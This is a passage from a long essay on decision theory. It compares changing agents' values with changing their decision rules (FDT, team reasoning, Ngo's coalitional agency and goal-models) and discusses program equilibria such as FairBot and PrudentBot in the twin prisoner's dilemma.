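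A more flexible taste could fix all these cases, because outcomes can include how an agent chose, so some utility function will always give the right answers. But the agent's taste for one-boxing would have to exceed S exactly when (2q − 1) × L does. To match FDT's verdicts, it would also have to disappear when the predictor relies on something like her nationality instead of modelling her reasoning. She would then need FDT's calculation to know what she wanted, so her values and her rule would be separate in form only.

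Another test is to ask what she wants once her choice in the dilemma is settled. Suppose both sentences are final, and a guard offers to take four years off the clone's sentence if Twinky serves one more year. If a is 1/2, she accepts, because four of the clone's years matter as much to her as two of her own. A selfish agent who follows FDT refuses, as long as nobody has predicted her answer and the clone has no similar offer. Since only π(x, x) enters the utility of *Homo kantiensis*, once she has stayed silent she doesn't care whether the clone has confessed, although this decides whether she serves one year or ten, and Roemer's agent would care about it a great deal.

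The guard must not toss a coin to decide which twin to ask, because then a selfish agent who follows UDT may accept as well. Before the toss, a policy of accepting would give her an even chance of serving one more year and an even chance of serving four fewer, provided her clone had the same policy. Alger and Weibull have a similar example, in which chance makes one person richer than another and the richer one can give some money away. Suppose they have $90,000 and $10,000, and well-being is the logarithm of wealth. A *homo moralis* with k = 1/2 gives about $23,300, and so do an altruist with a = 1/2 and a selfish agent who follows UDT and assigns probability 1/2 to the other person sharing her policy. An observer therefore couldn't tell them apart by the gift alone.

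### Whether a new utility function answers the question

A commenter on Schwarz's post objected to changing the agent's values. He compared decision problems to the small tests that programmers run on software, and argued that a correct decision theory should pass them all, however contrived. Changing the utility function, he said, only lets an incorrect theory avoid some of its failures. He thought it also abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, which leaves no standard for evaluating decision theories. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standards FDT fails every test in the post.

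The commenter is right that Schwarz's proposal doesn't help someone who has selfish values and wants to know how to act on them. If Twinky asks how to spend less time in prison, telling her to love her clone doesn't answer her question, and she might not want to change her values. Under CDT, a pill that secretly made her care about the clone would make her more likely to stay silent without affecting what the clone did.

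But Schwarz was proposing a design, and a designer can separate goals from strategies by using one set of goals to evaluate the agents and giving the agents another to act on. He judges his agents by the years they serve in prison, while each agent also cares about the years the others serve. Alger and Weibull make the same separation when they let payoffs determine which types spread and utility determine what people do. Schwarz's proposal still weakens the case for FDT as a design, because an agent who already cares enough about others may gain little from a new decision rule.

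### Morality as a filter

People keep promises and look after their children, but it isn't obvious whether their motives for doing so belong to their values. In a discussion on LessWrong, SilasBarta (2010), in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, argued that these motives may reflect how people choose. He calls a situation like Parfit's hitchhiker a *Parfitian filter*, because only people who would pay come out of it alive. In his version, Omega rescues a traveller if it predicts that she will pay it one cent afterwards, and they never speak. SilasBarta compares two explanations of why a survivor pays:

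- She values Omega's welfare as well as her own.
- She values only her own welfare, but has a decision theory that can get through the filter.

SilasBarta thinks both explanations fit her behaviour and prefers the second, because it doesn't assume that she cares about Omega for its own sake. He extends this to parents, with natural selection in the role of Omega, since people exist only because their ancestors looked after their children. A parent could therefore be selfish and still make sacrifices, if she had inherited a decision theory that favours them. He doesn't deny that parents feel love. Drawing on the philosopher Gary Drescher, he suggests that moral feelings are how people recognise that an act can be a means to an end without causing it.

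A commenter called Perplexed preferred to assume the opposite, that evolution gave people a more or less standard decision theory and then adjusted their utility functions. On his account, people dislike breaking promises and are bad at lying, so the driver can read the hitchhiker's body language, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking her promise would feel worse than paying. Parents include their children's welfare in their utility functions, and prisoners dislike informing on their friends. Perplexed saw no need for a new decision theory to explain any of this.

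SilasBarta's appeal to simplicity supports an explanation based on values equally well. He says that restricting people to decision theories that survive selection adds no assumption, because selection operates in any case. But selection also operates on utility functions, so restricting people to values that survive adds no assumption either. Perplexed also complained that he couldn't tell which decision theory the selfish parent was supposed to have. And even if a parent's love exists because it helped her ancestors' genes to spread, she isn't necessarily selfish. Alger and Weibull distinguish the *ultimate* reason for a gift, which may be its effect on reproductive success, from the giver's *proximate* motive, which may be a concern for fairness.

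Commenters proposed several tests. Perplexed pointed out that comparing what hitchhikers pay with and without a promise could distinguish honour from fondness for the driver. Another commenter proposed looking at parents whose own parents made no sacrifices for them. If these parents still sacrificed for their children, he thought, the comparison with the hitchhiker would be poor, since hitchhikers don't pay drivers who never gave them a ride. SilasBarta replied that the first parent to behave this way would have to be a random mutation, but later generations would owe their existence to the trait.

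Some people don't want children but look after them devotedly once they have them. Like SilasBarta, the same commenter eventually took this as evidence against treating concern for one's children as a basic value. It is weak evidence, because a person can care about the welfare of any child she has without wanting to have one, just as someone who dreads getting a dog may still pay large vet bills once they have it.

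Participants also disagreed about whether a promise strictly limits what a person will do or is one consideration to weigh against others. One participant compared promises to Nozick's *side constraints*, which rule acts out instead of weighing against them. Perplexed answered that he had rarely met anyone who wouldn't break a promise if the stakes were high enough, and inferred that breaking a promise has a finite disutility.

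But a willingness to break promises at some price doesn't show that honour is a value, because FDT also limits how much a hitchhiker would pay. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time, a selfish hitchhiker who follows FDT would pay up to about $989,900 for the ride. If the driver were right only 60% of the time, she would pay up to about $333,300. A hitchhiker who follows CDT and has a sense of honour worth $50,000 would pay up to $50,000 in both cases. Varying the driver's accuracy could therefore distinguish the two hitchhikers. This test would be less conclusive with real people, because their feelings may also change with the situation. Someone may feel more grateful for a bigger favour, or more ashamed to cheat a person who can tell what she intends.

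SilasBarta himself observed that a traveller could get through the filter because she felt honour-bound or grateful, feared hellfire, or liked giving money to beings like Omega. Omega would rescue her in every case, since it looks only at whether she would pay. Natural selection favoured people who keep promises, but for the same reason we can't tell from this whether they do so because of their values or because of how they reason.

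## Accounts of agency that form values and procedure together

If Twinky and her clone each care about the other's sentence as much as their own, they want exactly the same outcome. Both confessing is still a Nash equilibrium, though, so they could agree completely about values and serve five years each. The difficulty is easier to see in a game called *Hi-Lo*, in which each of two players chooses High or Low without knowing what the other will do:

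| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Choose High | 10 each | 0 each |
| Choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

High seems the obvious choice. *Testing team reasoning* notes that there is little experimental evidence on the game, but that virtually all players choose High. It is surprisingly hard to explain why High is the right choice.

An agent who picks the best reply to what she expects from the other player must start with an expectation. Let p be her credence that he will choose High. High is then worth 10p to her and Low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose High if p is above 1/11. But if she is sure that he will choose Low, she should choose Low too. Both players choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low.

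Knowing that the other player is rational doesn't help her. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that a rational player chooses High if he expects her to choose High, and Low if he expects her to choose Low. What he expects depends on what he thinks she expects, and so on. They conclude that even if both players are perfectly rational and both know it, we can't deduce which option they will choose.

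One could argue that someone with no information should set p at 1/2, which makes High worth 5 and Low worth 0.5. But if the other player reasons the same way, he is certain to choose High, so 1/2 was the wrong credence. This argument reaches the right answer from a belief that the agent would give up if she thought longer. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory for a theory of rational choice to have to rely on imperfect reasoning in such a simple game.

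Making the players more altruistic doesn't help either. Their payoffs are always equal, so if each gives the other's payoff a weight of *a* relative to her own, every number in the table is multiplied by 1 + *a* and the incentives stay the same. A *homo moralis* chooses High if her degree of morality *k* is above 1/10, but she does so even when she knows the other player will choose Low, and then both get nothing. Selfish agents who follow FDT can solve the game if they think they probably compute the same function. An agent who gives this a probability above 1/10 should choose High even if she expects anyone who computes a different function to choose Low.

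### Asking what "we" should do

*Team reasoning* is a theory that the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed partly to solve Hi-Lo. Someone who reasons in this way asks which combination of acts would be best for the group, and then does her part in it. Gold and Sugden set out her reasoning as an argument, where S is the group and U is a payoff function that scores outcomes for the group:

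1. I belong to S.
2. Everyone in S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge among them.
3. They all want U to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge too.
4. One combination of acts, A, gives a higher U than any other, which is also common knowledge.
5. So I should do my part in A.

Something is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone in it knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A person *identifies* with a group if she thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. In Hi-Lo, the group's objective U can be the payoff that both players get. U is highest when both choose High, so each player should choose High. A player doesn't need a prior belief about what the other will do, because she can work out from the same premises that he will choose High.

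If S contains only one person, the argument becomes ordinary reasoning about what to do, so individual choice is a special case of team reasoning. The argument doesn't cover ties, which Gold and Sugden leave aside. When two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, for example, "you go first" and "I go first" are equally good for the pair, so the fourth premise is false and no conclusion follows.

Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, use the Hi-Lo game to argue that team reasoning is more than individual reasoning with more generous preferences. The players' own payoffs already match what is best for the team, so replacing them with the team's payoffs changes nothing, and a player reasoning individually still cannot determine which option to choose. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, accordingly describe two changes: people sometimes want the group's payoff to be as high as possible,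 and they also use a different method to work out what they should do given what they want.

Only the second change matters in Hi-Lo, but the twin dilemma requires both. Suppose the group's aim is to minimise the total sentence, which is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years otherwise. Twinky's choice depends on her aim and her way of reasoning:

| | Picks the best reply to what she expects | Picks the best combination and does her part |
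|---|---|---|
| Wants a short sentence for herself | Confesses | Picks "I confess and the clone stays silent", so confesses |
| Wants a short total sentence | Stays silent if she thinks the clone might | Stays silent |

In the table, Twinky's aim and her way of reasoning are separate, but on Gold and Sugden's account she acquires them together. They think anyone who reasons about how to achieve something must already have assumed who is acting. Twinky can argue "I should confess" from premises about herself, and "we should not both confess" from premises about the pair. Gold and Sugden don't think these arguments conflict, because she has to regard either herself or the pair as the agent, and so can't consistently accept both sets of premises.

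According to Karpus and Gold, Bacharach and Sugden both hold that every goal is some agent's goal, and so one can't assess goals without first saying who the agent is. If they are right, separation fails early, because one can't say what Twinky is trying to achieve in the dilemma before knowing whether she is reasoning as an individual or as a member of a pair.

Identifying with a group determines whose payoffs count in a member's values, but not how she combines them. Gold and Sugden also have to assume that a member wants to promote the combined interests of everyone in the group. Two sisters could both identify with their family but disagree about whether to maximise its total welfare or look after its worst-off member first, so the argument needs a third premise as well as a second.

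### When people identify with a group

Team reasoning explains why people who identify with a group choose High, but it also has to explain when people identify with a group. Otherwise, one could explain any act by saying that the person was thinking as "we" if she cooperated and as "I" if she acted selfishly. Karpus and Gold compare three replies to this problem.

Bacharach's account is psychological. He thought that people see a problem through either an "I" frame or a "we" frame, much as they see either a goblet or two faces in the well-known drawing, and that they don't choose which. Belonging to the same social category, having common interests or meeting face to face can prompt people to think as a group, and so can the structure of the game. Bacharach expected the "we" frame to be more likely when some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another available outcome, and less likely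 when a player could gain by exploiting someone who was doing her part for the team. Alessandra Smerilli later formalized the second idea in a model where the temptation to exploit makes players waver between the two frames.

Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma both have an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another outcome, but only in the prisoner's dilemma can a player gain by exploiting the other. Bacharach's account therefore predicts more team reasoning in Hi-Lo. This fits Gold and Sugden's report that between 40% and 50% of people typically cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money. But we would also expect less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if some people were selfish and others were not.

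*Testing team reasoning* offers more direct evidence, a correlation between group identification and coordination in pure coordination games. In these games players need to make the same choice, but unlike in Hi-Lo, no matching choice is better than another. They are a better test than Hi-Lo in one respect, because when almost everyone chooses High, there are few coordination failures that a lack of group identification could explain. The correlation doesn't show whether identifying with a group makes people reason as a team or helps them coordinate in some other way.

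Sugden replies that people can choose to reason as a team, but that no theory of rationality can tell them whether they should. Anyone who says that a choice serves someone's goals has already assumed whose goals matter. But he thinks people reason as a team for mutual advantage and may first want assurance that others will do the same. Bacharach's team reasoners lack this protection and may cooperate with someone who exploits them.

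The difference matters if Twinky isn't sure what the clone will do. Suppose he reasons as part of the team with probability w and otherwise confesses. Staying silent never makes the total sentence longer, so if Twinky cares only about the total, she stays silent whenever w is above zero. But if she stays silent, her own expected sentence is shorter than the five years she would get if both confessed only when w is above 5/9, the same threshold as for a rare silent type among people who confess. If mutual advantage requires her expected sentence to be under five years, Sugden's reasoner stays silent only above this threshold.

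In a third reply, the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that people can rationally choose whether to act as individuals or as part of a group. If someone sees that a group she belongs to could bring about outcomes she prefers to anything she could achieve alone, she should act as part of the group because doing so best serves her personal goals. On this view, values still come first, and the agent's way of reasoning is a means to satisfy them.

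Karpus and Gold ask why personal goals should have this priority once we accept that groups can also be agents with goals. Donald Regan's cooperative utilitarianism avoids favouring the individual by fixing a utilitarian goal from the start, but this makes it a theory of morality rather than of rational choice. Hurley's view also faces the problem that Gauthier had with dispositions. Twinky may benefit from belonging to a pair that stays silent, but she would serve her personal goals better still by confessing while letting the clone act for the pair. Gauthier's later proposal, from 2013, requires rational agents to follow a single set of directions that is efficient and fair to everyone. Karpus and Gold consider this similar to team reasoning, but object that he gave no argument that following the directions is rational.

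The step from group identification to action is explicit enough for anyone to check, but there is no agreement on what makes people identify with a group or whether they should.

### Agents made of other agents

In team reasoning, several people think as one agent. Richard Ngo has proposed that a single agent is something like a group. His argument about UDT had led him to choose a policy together with a way of forming values. His theory of *coalitional agency* treats an agent as a set of subagents that have their own beliefs and goals, and that partly cooperate and partly compete. These subagents may contain smaller subagents. He hopes the same theory will apply to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries.

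The standard way to combine several expected utility maximisers is to form a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a group that maximises expected utility has to do this. Ngo thinks the method is too inflexible. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get, so the combined agent gives all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe could decide the matter. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but a combined agent that prefers the toss to both of its results violates independence, as the mother in Diamond's example does. Whoever lost the toss would also have a reason to back out.

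A critic replied that people with such utilities would be happy with equal weights. Suppose the ingredients could make 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob in one case, and 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob in another, and the two cases are equally likely. Alice and Bob each get 5.5 cakes on average if they share the ingredients equally, but 6 if all the ingredients go to whoever can get more cakes from them. And if each extra slice is worth less than the last, maximizing a weighted average will divide the cake between them.

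Ngo accepted these points but said that the approach fails when bargaining is not ideal. To average people's utilities, someone has to find out what they are, and Alice can exaggerate how much she wants cake. She might even become someone who gets very angry without it, so that her claim becomes true. Wei Dai, thinking of AI systems, suggested that the parties could rely on evidence of one another's original values. Ngo doubted this would work between equally intelligent agents, because each would be as good at hiding its goals as the other was at discovering them.

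Another critic argued that Alice and Bob would still want a combined agent of the standard kind, because under any other arrangement they would miss a deal that made both of them better off. Ngo answered with the example of a married couple. Two spouses who make separate decisions will sometimes work against each other. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while taking the other's interests into account. But the other spouse would have no way to make sure their interests continued to count, so both have reason to keep some power and put up with some waste.

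Ngo therefore thinks that subagents should agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of a utility function. He wants it to be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each subagent does best by following it. His model is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. If Alice cuts the cake unevenly, Bob takes the bigger piece, so she cuts it evenly. (The rule works less well if they want different parts of the cake. If Alice knows that Bob cares mostly about the icing, she can give him slightly more than half of it and keep nearly everything else.)

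A procedure like this doesn't obviously have beliefs or goals, but Ngo suggests more elaborate procedures that would. Subagents could bet on what will happen, and the betting odds would serve as the whole agent's beliefs. They could bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward if it succeeds. They could also vote on what to pursue, for instance by *random ballot*, which gives an option with 30% of the votes a 30% chance of winning. Ngo likes that this encourages subagents to compromise, but notes that they would also have an incentive to start from extreme positions to win more concessions.

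A coalitional agent's values depend on its decision procedure. Suppose 60% of its subagents want to travel and 40% want to save money. Under majority voting, the agent wants to travel. Under random ballot, where a randomly chosen subagent decides, it has a 40% chance of wanting to save, even though the subagents want the same things as before.

Even so, the subagents that bargain over the procedure start out as expected utility maximisers with their own values, so separation still holds for the agent's parts, though it fails for the whole. If the parts are also coalitions, the same question arises about their parts. Ngo would then need either to find some smallest parts with ordinary values or to explain how values can arise without such parts.

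Critics doubted that the theory needs coalitions. One suggested that a single agent could decide which other agents to listen to and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to leaving companies out of economics on the grounds that everything a company does comes down to contracts between individuals. His comparison supports coalitions as a useful level of description, but it doesn't show that individual agents must be coalitions. Another critic questioned whether one theory could apply at every scale. The parts of an animal survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation between them, while members of a community can prosper at each other's expense.

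Harsanyi's theorem is exact, and formal models exist for betting markets and for auctions of the right to act, but nobody has shown how to combine them in one agent. Ngo's central conjecture is that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at roughly the arrangement of markets, auctions and votes he describes. He has not proved this, and he calls the work vague and tentative.

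### Honesty boxes

Ngo later described the contrast as one between *centralised agents*, whose parts have little freedom, and *distributed agents*, whose parts have a lot. Expected utility theory describes centralised agents, which he thinks are more efficient. Distributed agents are more robust because they can cope better with events nobody planned for. Ngo hopes that coalitional agents could have both advantages. He has no formal definition of a distributed agent, partly because it is hard to define robustness to situations no one can predict.

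The members of a distributed agent need some way to act together without a leader. Ngo proposes that they have *procedural values*, which are values about how to act, such as honesty. These values help people coordinate even when their final goals differ. In some small towns, for example, people leave goods for sale by the road with a box for the money. The seller and her customers may care about completely different things, but she can trust them not to steal.

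Dai questioned whether such values were needed. He asked about fully independent agents who all share the same values, and expected them to coordinate easily because none would gain by lying to the others. He added that FDT and UDT were partly attempts to explain how agents with different values could coordinate, and that after many years nobody had a good account of this. Ngo replied that agents can share values without trusting each other. Everyone in a dictatorship may hate the dictator and still be unable to act against him. The citizens could appoint a leader, but the dictator might then corrupt or impersonate her. If the citizens were all known to be honest, they could establish how many of them wanted him gone.

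Dai answered that these citizens don't share values in his sense. Each would like the dictator removed, but would prefer that someone else took the risk. He used "agents with the same values" to mean agents who assign the same utility to every possible history of the world, including histories in which they themselves die.

He also thought that ordinary game theory could explain honesty boxes. In a small town, someone might see a thief, and the damage to his reputation would far outweigh the value of the goods. Suppose a jar of honey costs $5 and there is a 1% chance that someone is watching. Then anyone who values his reputation at more than $500 loses on average by stealing it. Paying is a Nash equilibrium even if no one values honesty.

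This explanation doesn't cover a customer who still pays when everyone else has left town for a holiday. Dai suggested that because no one can work out the best strategy every time, people may store a rule like "don't steal" and follow it even when it no longer serves their aims. He regarded this as a minor addition to game theory that would matter little when the stakes were high.

Ngo thought these cases revealed a deeper problem. Game theory starts with each person's final aims and derives a strategy from them. In Ngo's view, groups instead start by training habits and ethical values into their members. A child learns not to steal because adults praise and punish her, not because she has calculated that honesty will get her what she wants. On this account, "stored" is the wrong word for her honesty, since she never derived it from anything.

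The two explanations predict different behaviour when someone has time to think. If honesty is a stored shortcut, a customer who becomes certain that nobody will find out should stop paying. If honesty was trained into her, she may go on paying and feel that stealing would be wrong. Many people would probably go on paying, which supports Ngo's account of where honesty comes from. But this doesn't show that game theory is the wrong framework, because one can add honesty to their utility functions and apply the theory as before.

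Ngo also argued that agents with the same utility function can distrust each other, because they may not know that their values are the same. Suppose two agents each have one unit of resources, and each could give it to the other, who would get three units' worth of use from it. They both want the same thing, but each thinks there is only a 25% chance that the other shares her values, and sees no value in what the other does if not. From either agent's point of view, the results are worth:

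| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 3.75 | 1 |
| Keep | 4 | 1.25 |

Each agent does better by keeping her resources whatever the other does, although both would prefer that they both give. They are in a prisoner's dilemma despite having identical values. If they were known to be honest, each could tell the other what she wanted.

Dai's original claim still holds in this example if he assumes that the agents know they share values. Game theorists also have models for players who are unsure of one another's payoffs. Hi-Lo is a better case for Ngo, because the players can be certain that they want the same thing and still have no reason to choose High from best-reply reasoning alone. But agents who follow FDT and know that they compute the same function would both choose High without needing procedural values.

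Ngo doesn't claim that every shared value helps. Members of some honour cultures, for example, share the view that many kinds of cooperation are weakness. A value's usefulness to a group therefore depends on what it leads people to do together.

A procedural value can count as a value for a group's member and as procedure for the group, which makes the two hard to separate. An honest customer may care about being honest, which a utility function can represent. For the town, her honesty is part of how it gets things done. Someone designing the town's procedures would have to decide what its members should care about, even if each member's values were separate from her decision rule. This argument is informal so far, since Ngo has no mathematical model of how a group instils procedural values or which ones it should choose.

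### Goals as models of how the world should be

In the 2026 essay *On Goal-Models*, Ngo questions whether utility functions are a good way to represent goals. A *goal-model* is like a person's picture of the world, except that it represents how she wants the world to be. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. A goal-model is much more detailed but covers only situations fairly close to the goal.

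Ngo describes an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. She has an idea of how its parts should fit together and keeps adjusting her plans to match it more closely. She might not be able to say whether she would take a 60% chance of one cathedral over an 80% chance of another. The method for measuring utilities with holidays and lotteries relies on answers to questions like this. If she has none, her preferences violate completeness, and no utility function represents them in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern required.

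If goals take this form, values and procedure are more closely connected than in team reasoning or coalitional agency. CDT and EDT can use any utility function, but a goal-model doesn't supply the numbers that either formula needs. It comes with its own procedure, which is to compare the world with the model and reduce the difference.

That procedure doesn't work for someone who is far from her goal. A student who hopes to run a large company can't get there by small corrections, and has to choose between careers first. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by protecting their identities. Someone who thinks of herself as a good person picks plans that fit this image and avoids evidence against it. When a commenter asked where identities come from, Ngo replied that people prefer those that fit their earlier identities, which ultimately go back to what their brains found rewarding.

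Commenters also pointed out that the contrast with utility functions isn't absolute, since one can sometimes work out a ranking of options from a goal-model, at least for a limited range of choices. And an agent that represents beliefs and goals in the same way can make mistakes that a more conventional agent would avoid. One commenter described a decision transformer, a computer program that learns to predict moves from records of past games. To make it play well, one has it predict the moves of a player who went on to win. Suppose 90 out of 100 recorded players opened cautiously and half of them won, while the other 10 opened boldly and 8 of them won. Of the 53 winners, 45 opened cautiously, so the program will usually open cautiously too, even though bold players won more often. It needs a separate step that compares how often each opening wins, which a decision rule provides.

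The essay changes Ngo's account of what goals are more than his account of how groups cooperate. Identities now fill much of the role he had given to procedural values. He suggests that if many people adopt the right kind of identity, they can act together as a distributed agent, much as people who think of themselves as honest can run an honesty box. He doesn't explain which identities have this effect, or what someone should do when she can't tell whether others share hers. He calls the idea inchoate because he defines a goal-model by comparison with a world-model and doesn't yet know what a world-model is.

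## Commitment between agents who can predict one another

An honest customer is useful to a seller because she wouldn't consider stealing. In 1960, Thomas Schelling argued that people in a conflict can also benefit from closing off their own options. When no other agent is involved, a person rarely gains by losing an option, since she could have ignored it. But if someone else is trying to predict her choice, having fewer options can change what he does.

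The standard example is the game of *chicken*. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver's payoffs are:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

A driver should go straight only if her credence that the other will swerve is above 90%. Suppose she throws her steering wheel out of the window while he watches. He then has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so he swerves, and she gets 1. Her values haven't changed, and an agent who follows CDT would do the same, because throwing out the wheel causes the other driver to swerve. This fails if he doesn't see it in time, or if he has just thrown out his own wheel.

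### Programs that read each other

The driver's commitment is unconditional. Commitments that depend on what the other person has committed to can produce cooperation. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines players who submit computer programs to play a game for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. Twinky could therefore submit this program:

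- If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, confess.

If her clone submits the same program, they both stay silent and each serve one year. If either submits anything else, the other's program confesses, so the one who switched serves at least five years. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* traces such games back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

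Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that players can reach any combination of strategies, including random ones, that leaves everyone at least as well off as their *threat points*. A player's threat point is the best she can do when the others are trying to make her do as badly as possible. For Twinky this is five years, because a clone who wants to punish her will confess. To reach such a combination, the players use programs that carry out the agreed strategies if all the programs match, and punish anyone whose program differs.

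*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) describes a similar theorem for patient players who play the same game repeatedly. With programs, the result holds in a single round, but some very lopsided outcomes are also possible. In one program equilibrium, Twinky always stays silent and the clone confesses four times out of nine, so she expects to serve five years and the clone less than seven months.

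The test for identical programs is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two people wrote the same idea in different code, both programs would defect and each person would serve five years.

### Cooperation by proof

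If two programs each simulate the other and copy its choice, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead studies programs that try to prove things about each other. Its simplest example, *FairBot*, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as these axioms prove only truths, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

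Two FairBots could both cooperate consistently with their instructions, and it seems they could also both defect, so it isn't obvious which they will do. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had the same problem, since each cooperates only if she expects the other to. For FairBots, the outcome is determined by a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

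Suppose Twinky and her clone both submit FairBots. Let A be "Twinky's program stays silent" and B be "the clone's program stays silent", and write □ for "there is a proof that". The argument runs as follows:

1. Twinky's program stays silent if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. For the same reason, □A → B. The system can prove both statements from the programs' code.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
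3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining the last two steps gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
6. So each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both stay silent.

The fifth step relies on Löb's theorem, and the idea behind it is fairly short. Let S be "A and B", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S". (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. By the fourth step, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true. This is L itself, so we have proved L, and therefore S is true.

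The outcome depends on which choice requires a proof. A more lenient program would stay silent unless it could prove that the other will confess. But by the same argument, two of these programs both confess.

Actual programs can't search for proofs forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Andrew Critch and others had already shown that two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough, so Twinky's program and the clone's can cooperate without working through an endless series of proofs about each other's proofs.

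### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot stays silent with a program that would have stayed silent whatever Twinky did, and so serves a year that she could have avoided. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The other program would defect against a program that always defects.

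An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The proof in the second test can use an extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, PrudentBot would fail its own second test and couldn't cooperate with itself. To prove that PrudentBot defects against a program that always defects, one must show that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that this program cooperates. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, because it would prove everything, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

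If Twinky submits the program on the left and the clone submits the program at the top, Twinky's sentence in years is:

| | Always silent | Always confesses | Identity test | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always confesses | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Identity test | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| FairBot | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program in the table, but no program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

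Whether Twinky should prefer PrudentBot also depends on her values. If her concern for the clone is above the earlier threshold of 1/9, she would rather stay silent with an unconditional cooperator, so she should prefer FairBot in this case. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not making her sicker. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting her friends. The example is persuasive because few people care about viruses, and Barasz and colleagues add in a footnote that caring enough about viruses would change the payoffs.

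Programs can also avoid the endless regress without proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. Because every simulation has some chance of stopping, two of these programs eventually finish, and both cooperate. If Twinky submitted a program that always confesses, the clone's program would confess with probability 1 − ε, and she would expect to serve 5(1 − ε) years. That is worse than one year if ε is below 80%. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

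### Why selfish players cooperate

Selfish players who follow CDT can reach all of these equilibria. Suppose Twinky believes that the clone has submitted FairBot. Her choice of program affects what the clone's program does, though not which program the clone submitted. If she submits FairBot, she serves one year, and if she submits a program that always confesses, she serves five. She can see that FairBot is better without caring about the clone, valuing honesty or adopting a new supposition rule.

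This supports free pairing, because the players cooperate without any change to their values or their decision rule. Only the game has changed, so that each player's program can read the other's and neither player can step in once the programs start to run. If the programs couldn't read each other, submitting one would amount to choosing between silence and confession, and Twinky would confess. If she could change her program's choice after the clone's program had read it, she would wait for the clone to stay silent and then confess.

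Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that are only partly transparent, meaning they receive partial information about each other. They found in simulated prisoner's dilemmas that more transparency increased both how much cooperation could occur in equilibrium and how much emerged as more successful programs became more common.

Transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. It is still an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always confess, because if the clone's program confesses regardless of what it reads, Twinky will get at least five years whatever she submits.

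### When nobody can bind herself

In the original twin dilemma, Twinky has to decide in her cell and cannot submit a program. A CDT agent in her position confesses, even if she would gladly have submitted FairBot the day before. FDT matters here because an agent who follows it acts as though she had been able to choose her decision function, with the clone's reasoning taking the place of the program that reads it.

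The difference is clearest when only one side can commit. Suppose the clone submits FairBot, which can read a complete description of how Twinky makes decisions, while Twinky decides for herself. If she follows CDT, she confesses because the clone's program has already run. The program could not prove that she would stay silent, so it confesses too, and they each serve five years. If she follows FDT and the program can prove what she will do, she stays silent and they each serve one year.

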